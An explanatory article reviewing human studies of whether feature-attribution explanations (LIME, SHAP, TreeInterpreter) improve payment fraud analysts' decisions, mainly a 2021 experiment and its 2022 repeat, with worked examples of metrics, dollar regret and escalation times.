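# Do model explanations help fraud and money-laundering analysts? The evidence from human studies

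## What analysts see, what they decide and what a study can measure

Banks, payment firms and online shops use machine-learning models to find transactions that may be fraud or money laundering. The model scores each transaction or account by how likely it is to be illicit. When a model or a rule flags a case, the case is called an alert, and a fraud analyst (in laundering work, often called an investigator) reviews it and decides what happens to it. Next to the score, the analyst's screen may show an explanation, which is a short list of the facts that pushed the score up or down. Such explanations come from a branch of computer science called explainable AI, or XAI.

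Model explanations are supposed to improve analysts' work. Studies can test whether analysts who see them make fewer mistakes, work faster, or follow the model when it is wrong. Two controlled experiments, published in 2021 and 2022, examined this with professional payment fraud analysts. Most other studies used students, simulated users or a different task. The analyst's job determines what any of these studies can show, so it helps to look first at how an analyst handles a case.

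### One card payment, one laundering alert

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large, unnamed online merchant screens payments for fraud. A model scores each payment from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617. In the autumn of 2019, it approved 82.1 percent of transactions this way and declined 3.2 percent. The rest, roughly one in seven, fell in the review band, where an analyst decides. The shop's own rules also send some payments to review whatever their score.

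Suppose the camera order scores 560. The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the browser and device, the location of the buyer's internet address, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who investigates further or contacts the customer. Escalation leads to the right answer more often but takes far more time. An ordinary decision is quick. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports average decision times between 43 and 60 seconds, depending on what the screen showed. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured averages of 51 to 79 seconds with the same analysts, but these include ten minutes for each escalated case.

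If the analyst approves a fraudulent payment, her employer finds out when the real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back (a chargeback). The shop loses the goods as well as the money, and owes the card processor a surcharge. Because of chargebacks, researchers have past payments whose outcome they know. But a declined payment cannot produce a chargeback, so if the analyst wrongly turns away a customer, the only trace may be a lost sale.

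Suppose a bank customer deposits $9,000 in cash several times in one month. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting up a sum to stay under that threshold is itself illegal, so the bank's monitoring software flags the account. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual US bank examiners use, describes what happens next (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act). An investigator gathers the account records and the file on the customer's identity and business, searches the news, and writes a conclusion and a recommendation. A final decision maker, either one person or a committee, then closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

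Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau issued jointly with four bank regulators, a bank has to report cash deposits near the threshold only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rule. The investigator therefore has to judge the customer's purpose, while the fraud analyst mostly has to judge whether the person at the keyboard owns the card.

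She also has more time than the fraud analyst. The bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, counted from when a review finds grounds for suspicion. The amount of work per case is disputed. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020), FinCEN assumed that banks report 42 percent of the alerts they turn into cases and that evaluating a case takes about 20 minutes. Even 20 minutes is about twenty times as long as the fraud analyst gets. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a lobby group for banks, surveyed its members and estimated 21.41 hours per filed report, but only 15 responded. FinCEN's estimate per filed report was 1.98 hours. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, that figure covers writing, checking and filing the report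 but not the alert review before it, so the two estimates measure different work.

Money-laundering analysts often never learn whether their decisions were right. FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment". Banks do not have to confirm the crime, which is law enforcement's job. They also must not tell the customer about a report, so they don't get the complaints that can reveal mistakes in card fraud cases. Alerts closed without a report may leave even less of a record, because FinCEN says banks need not document a decision not to file.

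### What is in an explanation

The explanations in the payment experiments are feature attributions, which split a score, such as the camera order's 560, among the model's inputs, or features. A feature attribution starts from a baseline, the model's average output, and adds a positive or negative contribution for each feature.

score = baseline + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + … + contribution n

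For an invented model with six features it might look like this.

| Feature of the order | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 310 |
| Shipping address differs from billing address | +120 | 430 |
| Card is new to this shop | +85 | 515 |
| Internet address points to another country | +70 | 585 |
| Order value is $640 | +45 | 630 |
| Customer account is four years old | −40 | 590 |
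| Email address appears on 11 earlier orders | −30 | 560 |

Jesus and colleagues showed their analysts lists of this kind, with the largest contribution first. Features that pushed the score toward fraud appeared in red, and those that pushed it away appeared in green. The real model had 111 features and the screen had room for six, so the contributions shown would not normally add up to the score.

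An attribution describes the model and only indirectly describes the payment. The +120 means the address mismatch raised this model's score by 120 points. The analyst has to decide whether the mismatch is a sign of fraud in this case, since the buyer may have sent the camera as a birthday present.

Three methods for computing the contributions recur in the studies, and they can disagree about the same case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to those scores, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The feature weights in that sum are the explanation. Because LIME generates the copies at random, the result can vary from run to run, a weakness that *Why Should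 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees, like the merchant's. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) bases the method on a principle from game theory. A feature's contribution is the change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the baseline and the score.

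TreeInterpreter's contributions also add up exactly, but it uses a single order. It follows the case down each tree from the root and attributes each change in the average outcome to the feature the tree splits on at that point.

Lundberg and colleagues use a toy disease model to show why the order of features matters. The risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everybody else. The four combinations are equally common, so the baseline is 20. The tree splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, knowing about the fever raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and adding the cough raises it to 80, so the single-order method gives fever 20 points and cough 40. The opposite order would swap these shares, and TreeSHAP averages them to 30 each. Lundberg and colleagues then add 10 points of risk for any patient with a cough. The new tree splits on cough first, and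 cough's credit under the single-order method drops from 40 to 25, although the model now relies on it more. TreeSHAP raises it from 30 to 35. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) attributes this to a general fault in the single-order method, which gives splits near the root too little credit. The example does not show whether an analyst with a minute per case would notice the difference.

### Why explanations might help, and why they might not

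Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that people who know a field would notice when a model is right for the wrong reasons. In one of their examples, a text classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A fraud analyst might do something similar with a single alert. If the camera order's score rests largely on the shipping address, and the order includes a gift note, she can discount the score.

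Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, stated such hopes as hypotheses. An explanation might point the reviewer to a detail she would have missed. It might save time, since a reviewer who finds the model's reasons sensible can close the case sooner. When a case has more fields than a person can hold in mind, a shortlist may also reduce mental effort. They made all three benefits conditional on the explanation being reasonable, and thought it might well add mental effort in cases with only a few fields.

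The effort of reading an explanation matters more when the whole decision takes a minute. If six more lines add ten seconds per payment, the whole team has a sixth more work. An analyst who would have checked the shipping address anyway gains nothing from the explanation.

An explanation could be harmful if its reasons make the score look better founded than it is. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations and other automated systems, and they count this as a benefit. For a fraud team, greater acceptance is good only when the model is right.

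How much an explanation helps the analyst therefore depends largely on whether the list of reasons looks different when the model is wrong. An honest payment may score high because of the same mismatched addresses and new card as a fraudulent one, and in that case the explanation doesn't help the analyst tell them apart. This is hard to test in the review band, because it contains the payments the model is least certain about.

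### Why a study needs three arms

An experiment compares analysts under different conditions, called arms. In the data-only arm, the analyst sees only the case. In the score-only arm, she also sees the model's score, and in the explanation arm, she sees the case, the score and the explanation.

A study needs a score-only arm to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score. Suppose analysts get 70 percent of cases right with the data alone, 78 percent with the score added, and 78 percent with both the score and the explanation. A study that compared only the first and third conditions would report an eight-point gain for "explainable AI", although the score produced all of it. A two-arm study can also hide a benefit. If the score misled analysts and lowered their accuracy from 70 to 60 percent, and the explanation then raised it to 68, the same comparison would show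 a two-point loss and miss the eight-point gain from the explanation.

Amarasinghe and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study of five anaesthesiologists, who assessed the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. The doctors did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. The study did not test them with the model but without the explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations contributed anything.

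A further arm that showed analysts an explanation without a score would be hard to build, because a column of red and green lines roughly reveals the score. The 2022 experiment instead added placebo explanations, made of random or irrelevant features, to test whether the content of an explanation matters at all.

### What to count

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. Suppose an analyst reviews 200 payments, 30 of them fraudulent. The base rate, the share of reviewed cases that are fraudulent, is then 15 percent, the same figure that Amarasinghe and colleagues report for their merchant. If she declines 15 of the 30 fraudulent payments and 17 of the 170 legitimate ones, her recall (the share of fraudulent cases she catches, also called the true positive rate) is 50 percent. Her false positive rate (the share of legitimate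 cases she wrongly blocks) is 10 percent. Her accuracy is 84 percent, whereas approving every payment would catch no fraud and still be 85 percent accurate.

Precision is the share of her declines that were right, here 15 out of 32, or 47 percent. Jesus and colleagues prefer recall and the false positive rate because the denominators of those measures, the numbers of fraudulent and legitimate cases, stay fixed through the experiment. This lets researchers work out beforehand how many cases the study needs. The denominator of precision depends on how many payments the analysts decline.

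Studies usually also report the average decision time and the escalation rate, which is the share of cases that analysts pass upward. Some also measure agreement between analysts who see the same case. A common statistic for this, Fleiss' kappa, is 1 when they always agree and around 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Questionnaires about confidence or usefulness are common too, but they record what analysts think of an explanation, and analysts can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

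Overreliance means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Average accuracy can conceal both. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and people working alone are right in 70. An explanation that persuades them to accept everything the model says raises their accuracy to 80 percent, but they also accept all 20 of its wrong answers. To detect this, a study has to report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong. In payment review, a score such as 560 is hardly advice, so someone has to decide which scores count as a recommendation to decline before a study can measure whether analysts followed it.

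Anchoring occurs when a number or suggestion that a person sees first pulls her later judgement towards it. This can happen without her deferring to the model. An analyst who would have approved the camera order with a score of 510 may decline the identical order with a score of 610 and sincerely believe that she based her decision on the addresses. Weerts and colleagues point out that raw model scores are often badly calibrated, so cases with a stated probability of 70 percent may turn out to be fraud much more or much less often than that. An analyst who anchors on such a score starts from a wrong estimate of the risk.

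### Three grades of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of testing explanations into three levels. Later researchers studying fraud and alert review use this scale to classify their own studies.

Functionally-grounded evaluation, the cheapest grade, involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal measure as a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate for kinds of model that have already been tested successfully with human users. They also accept it when a method is still immature or testing it on people would be unethical. The difficulty is choosing a measure that is related to how useful the explanation is in practice.

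In human-grounded evaluation, real people do a simplified task. Lay participants cost less than experts and are easier to recruit in large numbers. The task can be quite abstract. In forward simulation, for instance, participants see a case and its explanation and predict the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that hardly anyone has to do this at work, and that skill at it may not carry over to real decisions.

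Application-grounded evaluation has experts do their real task, or a shortened version of it, and measures whether explanations help them do it better. It is the most expensive kind of evaluation and the most direct test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask that such studies measure, as a baseline, how much an explanation written by another person would help, which neither payment experiment did.

The scale ranks studies by how closely they resemble the job, not by size. Both payment experiments are in the top grade, but they used the same three analysts. The study by Weerts and colleagues, one grade lower, had 159 participants.

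## The 2021 experiment with three payment fraud analysts

The first of the two payment experiments came from Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company that employed six of the paper's seven authors. Jesus and colleagues presented it in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. As far as they knew, it was the first to compare explanation methods by their effect on real users doing a real task with real data. Later work has revised the findings. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under conditions closer to their daily work and found no evidence that explanations helped. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found no gain in accuracy among 37 participants, five of them professional analysts.

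### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

The researchers worked with the live fraud system of an online retailer. The retailer's model was a type of random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The researchers were not allowed to change the model, so they tested only methods that explain a finished model: LIME, TreeSHAP (SHAP for short) and TreeInterpreter.

The experiment used 1,300 payments from November 2019, all from the review band and all with a known outcome. The researchers chose the sample so that half the payments were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts see at work. Three professional analysts, all experienced users of the system, reviewed the payments in its web interface. They could approve or decline a payment but not escalate it.

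The experiment had three stages in a fixed order. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data alone, then 200 with the data and the model's score, and finally 900 with the data, the score and an explanation. Each explainer supplied the explanations for 300 of those 900 payments, so each analyst reviewed 100 payments per explainer. In each stage, a small share of the payments went to all three analysts so that the researchers could measure agreement.

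Every explanation was a red and green list of six features, whichever method produced it. The researchers replaced the technical feature names with plain descriptions and converted awkward values, such as times in seconds, into readable ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter ran with their standard settings. LIME has a random element, so the researchers fixed its random seed and had it make 5,000 altered copies of each payment.

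The researchers expected the score and the explanations each to improve the analysts' performance and bring their decisions closer together. They also expected the three explainers to have different effects.

The researchers chose the size of the first two stages partly to fit the analysts' working hours. Using the results of those stages, they calculated that 300 payments per explainer would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points. They called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10 percent of the time, a looser limit than the 5 percent used in many studies. When they compared several pairs of arms, they corrected for the added risk of finding a difference by chance.

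### Faster with the score, but less accurate

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
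| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 |

Seeing the score on screen cut the analysts' time per payment by 15 seconds, or a quarter, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). Over 200 payments, that saves about 50 minutes.

Accuracy fell from 62 to 51 percent, on a sample where random guessing would get about 50 percent right. The drop was statistically significant at the researchers' 10 percent threshold (p = 0.08) but would not have been at 5 percent.

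With the score, the analysts missed more fraud and blocked more legitimate payments. They declined 36 percent of fraudulent payments and 16 percent of legitimate ones with the data alone, compared with 25 and 20 percent with the score. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. Greater leniency alone would not explain both changes, because more lenient analysts would have blocked fewer legitimate payments.

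Jesus and colleagues suggest that the choice of cases may explain this. Every payment came from the review band, where the model is unsure, so the score could do little to help analysts identify the fraudulent ones. It may still have given them a reason to stop looking sooner.

The drop in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks, because the two arms did not contain the same share of fraud. The published rates reveal this, since accuracy depends on them as follows:

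accuracy = fraud share × recall + (1 − fraud share) × (1 − false positive rate)

Solving for the fraud share gives 46 percent in the data-only arm, 53 percent in the score-only arm and the planned 50 percent in the three explanation arms. Because the analysts approved most payments in every arm, they would make more mistakes in an arm with more fraud. With exactly 50 percent fraud and the same recall and false positive rates, accuracy would have been 60.1 percent in the data-only arm and 52.7 percent in the score-only arm. That would reduce the gap from 11 points to about 7, and the 11-point gap was already weak evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.08.

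Some of the time saving may also come from practice, because the data-only stage always came first. The researchers chose this order so that the analysts could get used to each new piece of information before seeing the next. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later found that reviewers decided faster as they worked through more cases, though most of their participants were not professionals. The three analysts in 2021 already knew the system and had less to learn. They also slowed down again with LIME, which came after the score-only stage, but they then had six more lines to read. The design cannot separate the effect of the score from that of practice.

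### What the explanations added

Accuracy was 5.5 points higher with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, 7.6 points higher with LIME and 8.7 points higher with SHAP. None of these gains counted as statistically significant, because a joint test across the groups was inconclusive and the researchers therefore did not compare individual pairs. Their abstract lists the improvement among the main conclusions without mentioning that it was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the 2021 study had attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to explanations, but the study reports no such result.

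The experiment does not rule out a gain of this size either. The researchers had planned the third stage to detect differences of 15 points, and all three gains were well below that. Correcting for the unequal shares of fraud reduces them to roughly 4 to 7 points.

The gains had different sources with each explainer. With LIME, the analysts caught hardly more fraud than with the score alone (27 percent against 25), and almost all of the improvement came from blocking fewer legitimate payments. With SHAP, they declined about as many payments as with the score alone, a little over one in five, but more of those payments were fraudulent. If the SHAP and data-only arms had contained the same share of fraud, their accuracy would have been within a point of each other, and the analysts were about 14 seconds faster per payment with SHAP. This is the study's most favourable result for explanations,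 but it depends on differences in recall and false positives that did not pass the test.

The tests on decision time gave firmer results. Analysts were significantly faster in all three explainer arms than in the data-only arm, with p-values from 0.0001 for LIME to 0.09 for TreeInterpreter. Oddly, TreeInterpreter had the weakest evidence even though it was the fastest on average. This can happen because the test compares the ranks of individual times rather than their averages, but the paper does not explain the pattern.

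No explainer significantly changed decision time compared with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues write that every explainer slowed decisions, but in their results decisions were 1.6 seconds faster with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Decisions with TreeInterpreter were significantly faster than those with LIME (p < 0.01) and SHAP (p = 0.091).

Explanations seem to speed up reviews by 9 to 16 seconds compared with the data-only arm, but the analysts were about as fast when they saw the score without an explanation.

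### How often the analysts agreed

The researchers used the shared payments to see whether the three analysts reached the same decisions. They report the average agreement between pairs of analysts, and Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement).

| What the analysts saw | Average agreement (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.7 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 63.3 | −0.02 |
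| Data, score and LIME | 84.6 | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 69.2 | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 64.1 | 0.15 |

The analysts with the score agreed on 63 percent of payments, but their kappa was −0.02 because they would have agreed about as often by chance. The analysts classed about 77 percent of the payments as legitimate. Two people who each approve 77 percent of payments at random will both approve a payment 59 percent of the time and both decline it 5 percent of the time, so they will agree on nearly 65 percent of payments.

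The researchers had expected the score to act as a common anchor and increase agreement among the analysts, but agreement fell. Agreement was higher with explanations than with the score alone, but only LIME raised it above the data-only level.

These figures depend on very few payments. The shared set was about 12.5 percent of each stage, or around 25 payments in each of the first two stages and fewer than 40 for each explainer. If one analyst changed her decision on a payment on which all three had agreed, two of the three pairs would disagree, lowering the average agreement across 25 payments by 2.7 percentage points. Five such changes would account for the whole drop between the data-only and score-only arms. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the shared set was too small, and add that kappa is very sensitive to disagreements about fraud when most payments are approved.

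### What the analysts thought of the explanations

After every payment with an explanation, the analyst rated three statements on a five-point scale: that the explanation covered all the relevant information, that it helped her decide faster, and that it was useful for making the decision.

Many of the analysts' ratings were neutral, and hardly any were at either end of the scale. Ratings for coverage did not differ significantly between the explainers. On speed, LIME's ratings differed significantly from those of both other explainers, and the researchers call LIME the analysts' least favoured explainer. Usefulness ratings differed significantly across the three explainers together, but not between any two of them. TreeInterpreter received the most positive answers, especially on usefulness.

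The analysts' ratings of speed fit the measured times, since LIME was the slowest explainer and TreeInterpreter the fastest. Their ratings of usefulness fit the accuracy figures less well, since accuracy was lowest with TreeInterpreter, although the differences were too small to rank the three explainers with confidence. The analysts answered no comparable questions in the data-only and score-only stages, so their ratings can be used to compare the explainers but not to tell whether they felt better informed with an explanation than without one.

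### Same payment, different reasons

Jesus and colleagues think LIME may have been rated poorly because its explanations were repetitive. Over the whole experiment, LIME's explanations used only 34 of the model's 111 features, while SHAP's used 89 and TreeInterpreter's used 107. One feature appeared in 89.7 percent of LIME's explanations, whereas TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3 percent of its explanations.

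An analyst who sees the same line on nine payments out of ten will soon stop learning from it. The repetition might also explain why agreement was highest with LIME, because the analysts saw much the same short list each time. The researchers tested neither idea, and the agreement figures are too unreliable to support the second.

The researchers also produced all three explanations for every payment in the third stage and counted how many of the six features two methods had in common.

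| Pair of explainers | Shared features (%) | Average number out of six |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0 | 3.2 |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0 | 2.5 |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5 | 1.4 |

So an analyst who switched from LIME to TreeInterpreter would typically see four or five new reasons for the same score on the same payment. Even SHAP and TreeInterpreter, the two most closely related methods, differed on almost half of the list.

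The explainers often showed quite different features, which makes it harder to treat the six lines as the model's reasons. This disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is faulty, because each defines a contribution in its own way. The choice of method detectably affected the analysts' speed and the ratings, but the experiment found no significant difference in accuracy, recall or false positives.

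### The limits the researchers state

Jesus and colleagues say the main constraint was how many analysts they had and how much time those analysts could spare. Both limited the number of reviews, so the tests could detect only larger effects.

They also could not control how difficult each payment was, how closely the analysts looked at each piece of information, or how fast the internet connection was. They thought only large randomised trials could even out these influences. The study's strongest results all concern decision time, which they consider their most volatile measure because a distraction or a slow connection directly lengthens it.

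The researchers tested only one way of presenting an explanation. They recommend studying whether other settings or visual designs would change the results.

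## The repeat with real fraud rates, dollar costs and placebo explanations

In the 2021 experiment, half the payments were fraudulent, a mistake on a $10 order counted as much as one on a $1,000 order, and the analysts could not escalate cases they were unsure about. Amarasinghe and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, thought these simplifications might have distorted the results, so they repeated the experiment without them. Four of the nine researchers, including Jesus, had also worked on the original. The team released its results as a preprint in 2022 and presented a shorter version at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in 2024.

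### Seven arms of 500 payments

The repeat used the same merchant, model and three analysts as the first experiment. The payments came from about eight weeks in the autumn of 2019, and all were in the review band, with scores between 500 and 617. The researchers kept the real fraud rate of about 15 percent. No analyst saw a payment she had reviewed in the first experiment. The analysts could now escalate a payment as well as approve or decline it.

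The experiment had seven arms of 500 payments each. The analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the data and the score, and then with explanations from SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME. The last two arms showed placebo explanations, to test whether any extra box on the screen made the analysts think again, regardless of its content. With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign different people to different arms, so they assigned payments to the arms at random and had every analyst work in every arm.

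One placebo arm showed features drawn at random from the model's own inputs. The other showed irrelevant details, such as the house number, the number of cents in the price, the second at which the buyer placed the order, or whether the amount contained a 4. An analyst could check these details on screen, but they did not correlate with fraud. For each payment, the researchers picked six of these details at random and randomly marked each as pointing toward or away from fraud.

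Neither placebo was completely uninformative. A random draw from the model's inputs will sometimes pick a useful one. The list of irrelevant details included the hour of the purchase and whether the buyer's first name appeared in the email address, either of which an analyst might reasonably treat as a clue.

After each payment, the analysts rated their confidence and whether they had enough information. They did this in every arm, including those without explanations. The researchers also interviewed all three analysts at the end.

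### What a wrong decision costs

Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy as the main measure of correctness with percent dollar regret (PDR), the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. To calculate it, they had to assign a dollar value to each kind of decision.

A good sale earns the merchant the value of the payment and may bring the customer back. Customers returned 2.3 times on average within a year. The researchers valued these later purchases together at three times the first payment, so a $100 sale is worth $400.

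If the analyst blocks that sale, the merchant may not lose it, because the customer may pay with another card. The researchers couldn't tell from the data how often this happens, so they assumed it happens half the time. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that the customer never comes back, since the analysts had told them that the merchant was confident of keeping its customers. The expected loss is half of $100 plus a tenth of $300, or $80.

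A missed fraud costs three times the payment, a figure the researchers set after consulting the analysts. It covers the goods, the card processor's surcharge, and the longer-term risks that word of lax checks will attract more fraudsters and that processors will penalise the shop for too much fraud. Declining a fraudulent payment earns and costs nothing.

| Payment of $100 | Analyst approves | Analyst declines |
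|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Earns $400 | Earns $320, so loses $80 |
| Fraudulent | Loses $300 | Earns and loses nothing |

With these values, the formula is:

PDR = (0.8 × value of good payments declined + 3 × value of fraudulent payments approved) ÷ (4 × value of all good payments)

The paper gives the weight for a missed fraud as −3, which makes sense as negative revenue. In the formula for losses, the weight has to be +3, because a negative weight would make each missed fraud lower the regret.

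Suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400, or $34,000. Analysts in the experiment who saw only the score declined 12 percent of good payments and missed 50.7 percent of fraudulent ones. At those rates they would block 10.2 good sales, which costs $816, and miss 7.6 frauds, which costs $2,282. The total of about $3,098 is 9.1 percent of $34,000. The reported PDR for the score-only arm is 8.9 percent. A small gap is expected because real payments vary in size.

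Approving all 100 payments would cost $4,500 (15 × $300), or 13.2 percent, and declining them all would cost $6,800 (85 × $80), or 20 percent. Approving everything would be 85 percent accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any arm, but it would cost more than their decisions did in every arm.

Accuracy and PDR call for different thresholds for declining a payment. An analyst maximises accuracy by declining only payments that are more likely fraudulent than not, but loses the least money by declining any payment whose chance of fraud exceeds 80 ÷ (80 + 300), or 21 percent.

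The dollar values are rough, and the researchers tested how much the results depended on them. They varied the cost of a missed fraud from one to six times the payment, the value of a customer's later business from zero to five times the payment, and the remaining assumptions. No combination produced a statistically significant difference in PDR between any two arms.

It is less certain whether the analysts were worth having. If a missed fraud cost only the value of the payment, the mistakes in the example would cost 4.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for approving everything.

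PDR also leaves out the time escalation takes. The researchers assumed that a senior analyst always decides correctly and takes ten minutes. An analyst who escalated every payment would have a perfect PDR of zero but take more than ten minutes per payment, so the dollar figures mean little without the decision times.

### Better with the score, no better with explanations

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Precision (%) | PDR (%) | Average time (s) | Approved (%) | Declined (%) | Escalated (%) |
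|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 9.5 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 22.4 | 5.9 |
| Data and score | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 42.0 | 8.9 | 51.3 | 80.8 | 17.0 | 2.2 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 38.4 | 9.7 | 67.3 | 83.1 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 81.7 | 15.5 | 2.8 |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 43.3 | 11.6 | 57.7 | 85.2 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
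| Data, score and random features | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 56.3 | 85.5 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 36.5 | 9.7 | 62.2 | 85.8 | 12.6 | 1.6 |

The score raised accuracy from 76.6 to 82.2 percent (p = 0.03), whereas accuracy had fallen with the score in 2021. The average time dropped from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds (p = 0.0001). The analysts caught the same share of fraud but declined fewer payments, so the whole gain in accuracy came from approving more legitimate payments.

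That gain was worth little money. In the example of 100 payments, the analysts would block 5.7 fewer good sales with the score than without it. This would save about $460, less than the $600 saved by catching two more frauds. The reported PDR fell by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But the analysts also passed far fewer cases to a senior colleague, which PDR does not count as a benefit.

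Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relies on the same signals as the analysts, so the score adds no new information about a payment and only helps analysts reach the same conclusion sooner. This would explain why the analysts caught no more fraud. It fits less well with the drop of more than a third in the false positive rate, unless that drop came from practice rather than from the score.

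None of the three explainers produced a statistically significant improvement over the score alone in PDR, accuracy, recall, precision or false positives. They also did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. Decisions took 16 seconds longer with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). LIME added 6 seconds, which was not significant.

To check whether one unusually slow or fast analyst could have produced these results, the researchers fitted a regression that allowed for differences between analysts and in payment value. The effects on time stayed almost the same. The three analysts differed a good deal in speed, but not significantly in PDR.

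The explanations may also have made the analysts more lenient. They declined significantly fewer payments with SHAP and LIME than with the score alone (p = 0.03), and recall was about ten points lower with all three explainers. But each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, of which the analysts caught roughly 37 with the score alone and 28 to 30 with each explainer, and a gap that small can easily arise by chance. If the gap is real, the leniency would cost this merchant money, because at SHAP's error rates the analysts in the example would save about $95 on good customers but lose about $490 to additional fraud.

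The LIME arm had the highest accuracy of all seven, the highest precision and the fewest blocked customers, but also the worst PDR, at 11.6 percent. If all payments had been the same size, its error rates would have given a PDR of 9.7 percent, so the analysts must have missed some expensive frauds. LIME's last place is weak evidence against it, because one missed fraud can change PDR by more than the gap between the best and worst arms in the table. In an arm of 500 payments averaging $100, missing a single $2,000 fraud adds about 3.5 points.

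### Where the 28 seconds went

The reported times include the ten-minute penalty for each escalated case, as the preprint's appendix shows. In the data-only arm, analysts escalated 5.9 percent of cases, which adds 35 seconds (0.059 × 600) to the average time. Subtracting each arm's penalty from its average leaves the time the analysts themselves spent.

| What the analysts saw | Reported time (s) | Escalation penalty (s) | Analysts' own time (s) |
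|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 13.2 | 38.1 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 67.3 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| Data, score and LIME | 57.7 | 15.6 | 42.1 |
| Data, score and random features | 56.3 | 7.2 | 49.1 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 9.6 | 52.6 |

Of the 28 seconds that the score saved, about 22 came from fewer escalations and only about 6 from faster decisions by analysts. The drop in escalations was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and the researchers say it contributed to the saving but don't estimate how much. They tested only times that included the penalty, so their p-value of 0.0001 does not establish that the analysts worked faster.

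The size of the saving depends on the time penalty for a senior review, a round number based on conversations with the analysts. The score would save 72 seconds per payment if a senior review took half an hour, but 6 seconds if only the first analyst's time counted. The researchers tested penalties of zero and 30 minutes in a sensitivity analysis, but they report the outcome only for PDR, whose formula doesn't include the penalty.

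The split matters to a fraud team because different people handle escalations and ordinary reviews. Fewer escalations free up senior staff, while the ordinary review queue moves only slightly faster.

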